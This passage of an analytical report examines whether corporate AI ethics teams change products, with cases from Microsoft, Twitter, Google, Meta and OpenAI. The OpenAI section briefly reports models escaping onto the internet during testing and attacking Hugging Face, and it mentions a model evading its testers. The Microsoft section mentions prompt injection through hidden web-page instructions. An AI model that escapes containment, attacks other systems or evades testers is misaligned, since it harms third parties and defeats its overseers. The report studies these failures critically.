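- Executives put speed and technical leadership first.
- Several departments share responsibility, so it is unclear who must act.
- The company keeps publicising its commitments while the reviewers have little authority inside it.

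Ethics workers had already described most of these problems. Frimpong adds the idea that reviewers have less influence when competition is stronger, so a review process that works when competition is weak could fail when it intensifies, even if nobody changes the rules.

The evidence comes from public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, including company policies, statements by executives, and journalism. Frimpong coded the documents alone and acknowledges that they cannot reveal confidential discussions or establish intent.

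The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Frimpong selected companies that faced strong competition and had public disputes about governance, so the study can't show that competition causes such disputes. It would need to include companies under less pressure, or compare the same company's reviews before and after a rival's launch. At Microsoft, Frimpong found less visible conflict but still counted the case as support, because even a company with well-developed procedures is exposed to pressure. By that standard, it is hard to think of a large AI company that would be a counterexample.

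Many of the same complaints predate the generative AI race. People interviewed by Rakova and colleagues in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, already said that ethics work had little authority. Competition may have made an existing weakness worse.

### Four explanations compared

Product teams may ignore ethics standards for four main reasons. Executives may want only the appearance of responsibility (deception). The ethics team may work too far from the people who control products and money (structural separation). Rivals may push managers to launch before reviewers can influence anything (competitive pressure). Or people may want to follow the standard but not know how, or not have the staff and data (lack of knowledge or capacity).

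The table sets out what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main cause. These are inferences from the accounts above.

| Explanation | Budgets | Timing | Response to bad findings | After public attention fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Money for publicity, little for tests or repairs | Announcements follow scandals or threats of regulation | Executives hide the finding and keep making the same public claims | The company soon cuts the programme |
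| Structural separation | Money for the central team, none for product teams to do what it asks | Reviews come late for most products, with or without a rival | The report reaches someone who has no duty to act on it | The programme continues with as little influence as before |
| Competitive pressure | Money and staff move to product work when a rival gets ahead | Reviews get shorter before contested launches | Managers accept the finding but launch anyway | Influence depends on what rivals are doing |
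| Lack of knowledge or capacity | Too little for experts and data, or enough money spent on poor tests | Even early reviews miss problems | The team tries to fix the problem and fails, or cannot tell if it matters | Results improve if methods, training or staffing improve |

The column on responses to bad findings is the most useful. Suppose a test six weeks before launch shows that a speech feature mishears one group of users far more often than another. Deceptive executives would restrict access to the result and advertise the product as fair. If the ethics team is too isolated, its report might stay with a product manager who has no budget to fix the problem. Under competitive pressure, the manager might agree with the report but still launch on time because a rival's product comes out that week. A team that lacked knowledge might postpone the launch and collect more speech, but then not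 know whether the smaller gap was good enough.

The time reviewers get before release can help distinguish competitive pressure from structural separation, but only if someone compares several products. If reviewers get two weeks for a chatbot with many rivals and two months for an internal tool, competition probably matters. If they hear about both a week before release, the company's structure is a more likely cause.

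A small ethics budget fits all four explanations. How the company divides the money, or what happens when it spends more, is better evidence. The company probably lacked capacity if extra staff and test data soon lead to better products, but probably didn't if teams produce better tests and managers ignore the results.

If a company cuts its ethics team after a scandal has left the news, the team may have been meant to deceive the public, or the company may be moving staff to catch up with a rival. An investigator would need to check whether the cuts follow changes in press coverage or competitors' releases.

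Several other observations fit all four explanations. They include vague principles, a high rate of completed forms, late reviews, complaints from ethics staff, and a product released with a known flaw. These are most of what outsiders can see, because the more useful evidence, such as internal budgets and replies to test results, is usually confidential.

So far, structural separation and lack of knowledge have the most direct support. The teams in Madaio and colleagues' workshops had volunteered to plan fairness tests and still struggled. Neither deception nor competition with a rival explains this well. The case of the ethics researcher whose findings could not affect a major launch is a better example of competitive pressure, although executives who cared only about appearances might also have ignored the findings.

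Deception is the explanation with the least direct evidence, but interviews with ethics workers would tend not to reveal it, because executives who planned it would have little reason to tell them. One possible sign is a responsibility unit that belongs to communications or corporate relations, as in the deliberate cases that Crilly and colleagues found.

One cause can also lead to another. Executives might create an ethics team in good faith, put it too far from the products, and give it less time once a rival appears. They may not have deceived anyone so far. But if they then learn from an internal audit that most product teams skip the fairness test, and they keep advertising that the company tests everything, it becomes fair to accuse them of deception.

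## When has a central standard changed a product?

Two companies have published enough for outsiders to trace what happened to an AI product after a complaint. In 2021 Twitter stopped using an algorithm to crop most photos, and in 2022 Microsoft withdrew software that guessed people's emotions from their faces. Each had a central team working on the problem, but it is harder to tell whether the team caused the change.

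### Who makes and applies Microsoft's rules

Microsoft's programme began with an advisory committee called Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, founded it in 2016 with the company's president, Brad Smith, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. A working group soon proposed the criteria by which the company still defines a "sensitive use", and Aether began reviewing such cases before release.

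In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which Aether's former chief counsel, Natasha Crampton, now leads. The Office took over the sensitive-use reviews and wrote the Responsible AI Standard with help from Aether's experts. Aether now mostly advises on new and difficult technology.

A review starts when an employee submits a case. According to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a responsible-AI champion then gathers the facts and checks whether an earlier case provides guidance. Only cases that are new or need more expertise go to a panel of specialists, so a decision about one product can serve as a precedent for the next.

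The panel has delayed at least one product, Custom Neural Voice, which produces synthetic speech that sounds almost identical to a real person. The product could help people with impaired speech but also fraudsters. Crampton told Reuters that the panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith (*Voice mimicry and mind control*, Euronews, 2021). The panel approved full release in February 2021, on condition that Microsoft verified the speaker's consent and that specially trained staff approved each purchase.

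Microsoft (2022) published the second version of its Standard on 21 June 2022. It divides each broad principle into goals, and each goal into steps that a product team must take. One goal, "fit for purpose", requires a system to offer a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. A reviewer can therefore object to a product even if it works as its engineers intended. For example, software might recognise a smile 99% of the time but still be a poor guide to whether the person is happy.

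Some of the Standard came from a failure that outsiders had found. In March 2020 academics tested speech recognition from five large companies. Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Microsoft's system did best but still got 27% of words wrong for Black speakers, compared with 15% for white speakers. Microsoft had introduced the first version of its Standard internally a few months earlier, and its own tests had not covered enough kinds of speech. It hired a sociolinguist, set out to collect more varied recordings, and wrote what it had learned into the new version. Microsoft's announcement does not give a later error rate, so it is unclear how far the gap closed.

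### The withdrawal of emotion inference

Microsoft announced the facial analysis decision on the same day as the new Standard. Its Azure Face service let other companies' software send a photograph and receive information about the face. One feature labelled the expression as anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. Others estimated age and gender or described hair, makeup and smiles.

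Microsoft's product team closed these features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It said it was dropping emotion inference because experts did not agree on what an emotion is, the link between expression and feeling varied between regions and groups of people, and the feature raised privacy concerns. It also said customers could use any of the features to stereotype people or unfairly deny them a service. Crampton told the New York Times that the gender tool recognised only two genders, which did not fit the company's values.

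Microsoft kept face recognition, which checks who someone is, but restricted access to it. New customers had to apply and explain how they would use it, and existing customers had a year to get approval. Simpler functions, such as detecting whether a photo was blurred or someone wore glasses, stayed open to everyone.

Microsoft kept the withdrawn features for uses such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. Customers who wanted emotion labels could presumably look for another supplier, so the decision may have reduced Microsoft's part in the harm more than it reduced the harm itself.

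In both announcements, Microsoft described the final decision as part of bringing the face service into line with the Standard, but did not name the executive or committee that made it. This is good evidence that the Standard was involved, but not that a reviewer overruled a reluctant product team.

### The Ethics and Society team

Nine months later, Microsoft dismissed its Ethics and Society team, a group in the AI division that helped designers and engineers apply the principles that the Office of Responsible AI wrote. A former member told the newsletter Platformer that people would read the principles and say "I don't know how this applies".

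The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven people, and that the company dismissed the rest on 6 March 2023, while it was cutting 10,000 jobs.

Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the reorganisation. John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, said that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. Scott also helped to oversee the responsible-AI programme, so some of the pressure on it came from one of its own senior sponsors.

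Montgomery said the work would move into individual product teams, and most of the people who left in October did transfer elsewhere in the company. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people responsible for its principles over the previous six years. *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2023) reported that the company announced more hiring for this work in May 2023. The dismissals therefore don't prove that Microsoft was spending less on responsible AI. But they did remove people whose full-time job was to turn the rules into design choices, just as the company was adding generative AI to many of its products.

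In 2022 the team tested one of those products, Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. When testers typed an artist's name and a medium such as "painting", the results were almost impossible to tell from that artist's own work. The team warned in a memo that the tool could damage Microsoft's brand, the kind of commercial argument that ethics workers elsewhere had learned to use. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work.

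Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries that October. The company said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if engineers made smaller changes, but it is unclear from either account what those changes were.

### What Microsoft counts now

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report gives many figures about the programme:

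- The Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including the latest year's 450 or more.
- More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.
- The company's AI Red Team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.
- 99% of employees completed a course on business conduct in which responsible AI is a prominent topic.

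These figures, like the earlier review counts, measure activity, not whether products changed. The sensitive-use figures work out to an average of roughly 240 submissions a year before July 2025, so the yearly number has nearly doubled. Microsoft may be building more products that are risky, or employees may be reporting a larger share of them.

The report also labels its figures inconsistently. The 450 are "reviews" in one place and "cases submitted" in another, and the nearly 2,500 generative AI items are called submissions, reviews and releases in different places. An employee can submit a product that never comes out, so the numbers of submissions, reviews and releases should not all be the same. Separate totals for products that reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions, delayed or refused would be more useful.

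There is some evidence that Microsoft has refused work. According to Eric Horvitz's website, reviews have led the company to decline or limit work for particular customers, though the page doesn't name them or give their number. Microsoft has also said that it declined to build and deploy specific applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

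Microsoft also publishes case studies, which come closer to showing a changed product. One covers Browse with Copilot, which lets an AI system carry out tasks on websites. Because a malicious page could contain hidden instructions for the system, the team staged realistic attacks, added several layers of defence and released a preview in which users could take control. These safeguards are real, but Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and any competent security team would have wanted most of them.

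### Twitter's cropping algorithm

Twitter began using the cropping algorithm in 2018 so that photos would appear at a consistent size and people could see more posts at once. The algorithm predicted where a person would look first by giving each point in the photo a "saliency" score based on data from human eye movements. It then cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020, users posted examples in which Twitter's image-cropping tool chose a white face over a Black one. Others complained that it favoured men or focused on women's bodies. According to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020), Twitter first replied that its tests before launch had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it had more analysis to do.

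Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, published on 1 October 2020, described those tests. Twitter had placed two faces side by side, recorded which one the model preferred, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. That was too few trials to reliably detect a modest bias, because chance alone can move the result by seven percentage points in either direction. If the model chose the white face 54% of the time, Twitter had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the bias by the usual statistical standard.

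Although it still had no evidence of bias, Twitter promised in the same post to rely less on automatic cropping and let people see how a photo would look before they posted it.

Twitter then ran a much larger test. Kyra Yee and Tao Tantipongpipat belonged to its central Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, known as META (no relation to the company Meta). Shubhanshu Mishra came from a research group that improved Twitter's models. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), the three researchers paired portraits of celebrities at random, 10,000 times for each comparison. An unbiased model would choose each group 50% of the time.

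| Comparison | Group the model favoured | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The users were right about race, but the model favoured women, not men. The researchers checked 100 pictures each of men and women to see whether the model focused on bodies. It cropped away from the head in at most three pictures in each set, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt.

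Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point for each comparison, but this covers only the random pairing. The smallest group had 213 portraits, so thousands of pairings reused the same faces. When the researchers scored each portrait separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men reversed and the preference for white women shrank. One possible reason is that many of the portraits had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out more. The results are solid evidence about this model and these pictures, but a less reliable estimate of what happened to users' own photos.

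The researchers also found a flaw in how the software used the scores. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.49, the model rates them as almost equally interesting. But because the software always picks the highest score, it crops around the first face every time anyone posts that picture. The researchers considered choosing a point at random, with higher-scoring points more likely. This would have reduced the bias, but two people posting the same photo could have got different crops.

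They recommended removing the algorithm where possible because, even if it treated everyone equally, it could not determine what a picture means to the person posting it. A crop around a shirt number, for example, can still cut off a woman's head. Twitter agreed in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that cropping was "a decision best made by people".

Twitter had already changed the product when it published the study's results on 19 May 2021. In March it had begun testing a version of its phone apps that showed photos of standard proportions in full, with an accurate preview, and it released this version to everyone in May. Some cropping continued because very long or wide pictures remained a problem.

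The META team lasted about another 18 months, until the mass layoffs of November 2022 that followed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October. Twitter needed ethics staff to produce the further studies of its algorithms that it had promised to publish, though not to keep the new photo display running.

### What helped the changes happen

The cropping and facial analysis cases are more informative when compared with two other Microsoft products, the voice software and the image generator. The cost assessments are partly inferences, because neither company published how the changes affected its revenue.

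| | Twitter's crop | Facial analysis | Custom Neural Voice | Bing Image Creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Sudden and strong | Years of criticism, with new laws under discussion | General worry about fake recordings | Ethics staff predicted complaints |
| Measurable defect | Yes, but measured after the promise to change | Mostly a dispute about scientific validity | No, the concern was misuse | Yes, testers produced near-copies |
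| Available substitute | Show the whole photo | Withdraw the features, keep face recognition | Sell to approved customers only | Block living artists' names |
| Cost to revenue | Probably low | Probably low | Unknown | Potentially high if it slowed the launch |
| Formal authority | No known veto for META | A company-wide Standard | A panel that had to approve release | No known veto for the team |
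| Result | Mostly removed | Withdrawn from general sale | Delayed, then released with limits | Launched, with disputed changes |

A measurable defect was not enough to change a product. The image generator's problem was easy to demonstrate, and engineers could have built a list of blocked names, but employees say the company did not use one. Measurement was not essential either, since Twitter promised to change its product before it had found any bias. Its later study was still useful because it gave the company a reason to remove the algorithm instead of adjusting it until the scores were equal.

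The low cost of withdrawing the facial-analysis features probably mattered more. Microsoft could not tell the New York Times how many customers used them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested that companies may have realised some of these systems had little commercial value. He expected them to be much slower to give up targeted advertising. The image generator, by contrast, was part of Microsoft's effort to bring OpenAI's technology to the public ahead of its rivals. When Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with AI a few months later, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year.

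Public pressure mattered most at Twitter, where anyone could reproduce the problem by posting a photo. Few people could check Microsoft's emotion labels this way, because the company sold them to software developers. Pressure on Microsoft built up slowly through academic criticism and proposed laws.

Formal authority has its clearest effect in the voice case. A panel that could withhold approval delayed the product's full release and secured conditions on its sale, even though no single failure had embarrassed the company and large customers such as AT&T and the insurer Progressive later found uses for the product. The evidence comes mainly from Crampton, who had an interest in showing that the process worked, and sales staff may have been in no hurry.

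Four cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since several often occur together. But the cases do count against the idea that a good technical finding is normally enough. The Ethics and Society team had such a finding, and its members say the company released the product without either of the fixes they proposed.

### Did the central teams cause the changes?

At Twitter, users rather than the META team seem to have started the change. The company made its promise on 1 October 2020, before the researchers collected their portraits in November. Twitter would probably have given people more control over their photos even without the study.

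The team could still have influenced the design of that control. The October promise left several designs open, including one in which users adjusted an automatic crop. The researchers may have shared early results with colleagues before the March trial, which would have strengthened the case for showing the whole picture. Internal design documents from those five months could settle the question. Without them, the safest conclusion is that the team explained the problem and perhaps made the solution more thorough.

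There is stronger evidence of a central team's influence at Microsoft, but it is unclear whether the Standard came before the decision to change the product. Reuters reported in BusinessWorld's *Microsoft stops selling emotion-reading tech, limits face recognition* that the company had been reviewing the science of emotion recognition since at least 2021. Employees were still writing the second version of the Standard then. They may have written its "fit for purpose" goal partly with the face service in mind. If so, the goal recorded a decision that Microsoft was already moving toward.

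Outside events could also have produced this result. European lawmakers were considering limits on this kind of technology, and Google had held back new emotion-reading features in 2020. But Google's decision also came from a central review panel, so it doesn't show that product teams would have acted without one.

The most convincing sign of the central team's influence is that Microsoft made so many changes at once. Critics had given the face team reasons to drop emotion labels, but the new controls on face recognition, which included customer applications and a list of acceptable uses, followed a pattern that reviewers had worked out for synthetic voices. Microsoft also decided to examine every AI system said to infer emotions, whether or not it used faces. A product team responding to criticism of its own service would have had little reason to do that.

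## What happens when a company moves, cuts or overrules the team?

Twitter's new photo display stayed in place after the company dismissed its ethics researchers, and Microsoft kept its Standard after it closed the Ethics and Society team. A rule is more fragile than a finished feature because someone has to keep applying it. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all broken up or moved teams that did this work. The companies usually confirm these changes and give a reason, but most accounts of the effects come from unnamed staff or leaked documents.

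### Google

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms (Alex Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, 2026). Later that year Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

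Google's best-known dispute over AI ethics involved researchers, not the staff who checked projects against these principles. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team that studied the ethics of AI. In late 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, and managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached internal reviewers too late. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

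These departures and Google's stated reasons are public, though the people involved still disagree about the motives. The written principles did not change, but managers had shown that they could block criticism of a technology the company was building.

WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported, from unnamed sources, that Google had divided its team of about 30 project reviewers in early 2024, after the team's founder left the leadership. A spokesperson confirmed that 90% had moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and that 10% had stayed, which would be about three people. Google presented the change as a way to strengthen the work.

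A year later, on 4 February 2025, Google changed the rule itself by removing the bans on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his co-author James Manyika cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In a later interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said "nothing's changed about our principles", because the main test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

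That test is much harder for a reviewer to enforce. Under the old rule, she could reject a project by showing that it was a weapon. Now she has to persuade her superiors that the harm outweighs the benefits, which may include a large contract and, in Hassabis's view, the defence of democracy.

Even so, some form of review survived both the reorganisation and the removal of the bans. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had advanced. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". If companies often give commercial reasons for ethical refusals, outsiders will underestimate how many projects ethics reviewers stop.

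Two months later, Google signed a classified agreement that let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had signed a letter against such deals. According to press reports that Turner reproduces, the contract says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

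Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the deal, argues that Google cannot weigh harms against benefits if it doesn't know what the customer is doing. Reviewers could assess the stated purpose of the drone contest, but a general licence for secret work has none, so even a conscientious reviewer would have little to examine after the contract was signed. Hassabis replies that the world has become more dangerous and companies need to work with governments. He gives a reason to take some military work but doesn't explain how Google would detect a use that failed its own test.

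Turner had also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for a seven-person review body. Executives could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would have recorded each time they did. Turner says Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal, and they never gave him an assessment. Turner is a critic describing private exchanges, and he acknowledges that readers cannot verify them.

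In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing an internal email, reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of the Journal's report, says staff told managers that the team would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini developers were building. Managers refused some requests to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind.

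Google said that combining its responsibility teams would give them more influence over the safety of models and products. The team's head, Helen King, said it would do the same work and keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on a Russian technology site.

Google had made the opposite argument in April 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Testers inside DeepMind can learn about a model early, but they answer to the people who want to release it. Moving them elsewhere can make them more independent of those people, provided their new bosses have no stake in the result. Global affairs has a stake because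 a damaging test result could make its work with governments harder.

The responsibility units in Crilly and colleagues' deliberate cases also belonged to communications or corporate relations, but this resemblance is weak evidence of trouble. The team that reviewed projects against the AI principles was already part of global affairs in 2024, and two years later a Google ethics review still had enough influence to end the drone bid. Stronger evidence would be testers starting to receive models later, or managers stopping them from publishing unwelcome results.

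### Meta

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported the decision, citing an internal post, and Meta confirmed it. Most of the team joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would bring them closer to product development and that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

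The team may not have had much influence to lose. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had left little of it, and that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length to carry out its plans. The report relied on people close to the team, but ethics workers at other companies gave researchers similar accounts. If the report is right, joining a product group could have been an improvement for some staff.

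Under a separate process at Meta, human assessors had to review app updates for privacy and other risks and approve them before they could reach users. In May 2025 NPR obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would confirm that it had met them.

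Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complicated issues. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Former employees told NPR that this would let engineers launch products faster with less scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises.

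Automated review is not necessarily worse than the human review it replaces, since a person assessing hundreds of similar forms may read them carelessly, while software can apply the same requirement every time. But the software depends on the product team's answers. In an invented example, 1,000 updates a year go through review, and 20 of them carry a serious risk that their makers have not noticed. If the system clears 900 updates automatically based on their makers' answers, most of those 20 could be among the 900. A human assessor who asked an awkward question might have caught some of them. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, which would help if the auditors looked beyond the questionnaires.

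In August 2025 Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined which chatbot answers employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Among other things, it permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

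According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. It said the passages about children were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also admitted its enforcement had been inconsistent. Other passages Reuters had questioned remained in place.

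It is unclear whether each of these approvers read and accepted the passage on children, or signed off on a long document after checking only the parts in their field. If they checked only those parts, their approval was partly a formality. Still, Meta's description of the passages as errors is hard to accept completely. The document gave sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers, so someone had to consider where the limit lay and write it down.

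In this case the problem was the rule itself, whereas the usual complaint about central standards is that people ignore them. The four steps from a rule to less harm, set out earlier, assume that the rule is worth following. A contractor who ignored the passage on children would have done better than one who applied it faithfully. Stricter enforcement would have made the chatbots worse, and stop authority would not have helped if the people who held it had already approved the rule.

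The chief ethicist was among those who approved the rules, so the case also doesn't fit the idea that harm follows when ethics staff have no say. It seems that nobody involved had both the independence to object and a reason to read the rules from a child's point of view. Reuters provided the outside scrutiny, and two weeks after its report, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

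### OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI closed the team and moved its researchers into other groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply into its research.

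Leike wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* describes a later Fortune report, based on unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power.

The promise's wording made it hard to enforce. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and tripled this every year. The team's 20 units would be a fifth of the total at the start, but less than 7% a year later. A team with a seemingly generous budget could therefore lose most of its relative importance without anyone breaking the promise. "Over four years" could also mean either 20 units throughout or 20 units in total, spread over the period. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI fell short of even the more modest interpretation.

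OpenAI has reorganised its safety work often since then. In 2024 it closed a team that worked on readiness for very advanced AI. It closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, as Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026 after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her departure alongside those of the head of safety systems and the former head of mission alignment. People leave jobs for many reasons, so her exit alone is weak evidence that OpenAI was abandoning ethics work.

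OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, which it set up in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July as part of a streamlining process. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

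The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, but disagree about whether this still counts as a Preparedness team. When an earlier head stepped down in 2025, a spokesperson said that several teams already shared the work, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

The team's rules continued to apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards once a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development as well as before release. The framework never gave the Preparedness team final authority over safeguards. A company-wide Safety Advisory Group recommends them, executives approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions.

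OpenAI soon had to use the framework. During internal testing, its models had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also found that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

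A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls it has introduced since:

- **During research**, the company trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
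- **Before staff use a model**, it must pass a review that includes alignment tests, and the company then monitors its behaviour.
- **Before public release**, another review considers protections against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale.

OpenAI also said, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, so this commitment is less definite than the 35-second limit, which an engineer can measure.

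The pauses are strong evidence that OpenAI's safety rules affected what the company did. Interrupting the most important training work is expensive, and the theory discussed earlier predicted that developers would be more likely to run a dangerous-capability test than to act on a bad result. The pauses are weaker evidence about the effect of the reorganisation. The Hugging Face attack began while the Preparedness team still existed, and the first pause came after the team's reported break-up. But the company had also just suffered a public security failure, which may have persuaded executives to pause regardless of how the safety teams were organised. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision.

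### Did the standards outlive the teams?

A company can keep a rule after moving the people who wrote it, but the rule may change or have much less effect.

| Change to the team | What happened to the standard |
|---|---|
| Google splits its project reviewers, 2024 | Reviews continued, but executives removed the weapons and surveillance bans a year later |
| Google moves DeepMind's responsibility team, 2026 | Google says the work is unchanged, and it is too early to check |
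| Meta breaks up Responsible AI, 2023 | Meta still had central rules, including harmful ones for chatbots |
| OpenAI closes Superalignment, 2024 | The promised computing power reportedly never arrived in full |
| OpenAI disperses Preparedness work, 2026 | The framework still applied, and the company paused training twice |

The OpenAI framework probably lasted because it did not depend on one team. It set thresholds, gave executives and a board committee defined roles, and by 2026 also helped the company meet its legal duties. OpenAI had no comparable procedure for keeping its promise to Superalignment. If the team asked for more computing power and a manager refused, nobody outside the company could see that OpenAI had missed its target.

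A standard that survives on paper still needs maintenance. In August 2026 OpenAI was already preparing a new version of its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Specialists in biological or cyber risk can each update their own part, but someone still has to notice when a danger crosses those boundaries, as when a model with hacking skills also evades the people testing it. TNW raises this objection to dispersing a central team, but also gives the best argument for doing so, which is that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed, while specialists beside the engineers can act on them.

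None of the three companies has published the data needed to decide between these views, such as how many launches reviewers changed or delayed before and after each move. Meta's case counts against assuming that proximity is enough, because its responsible-AI staff had joined the generative AI group almost two years before Reuters found the chatbot rules. Nobody has established whether any of them saw those rules or objected.

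The reorganisations may also attract more attention than they deserve. Moving a team changes what its members see and whom they can persuade, but this matters less when the company's leaders can rewrite the rules. Hassabis and Manyika could have announced the end of Google's weapons ban wherever the team sat, and OpenAI's executives could reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations both before and after they dispersed the Preparedness work.

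## What do older compliance offices show?

Older compliance offices have left much better records than AI ethics teams. Large private employers in the United States have reported the race and sex of their workers to the government since the 1960s, and environmental regulators keep files on individual factories. Researchers have used these records, interviews and long periods of observation to study when an internal office changes what an organisation does.

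### Equal-opportunity offices as symbols

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a national survey of 346 organisations to study when and why employers facing this uncertainty created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules.

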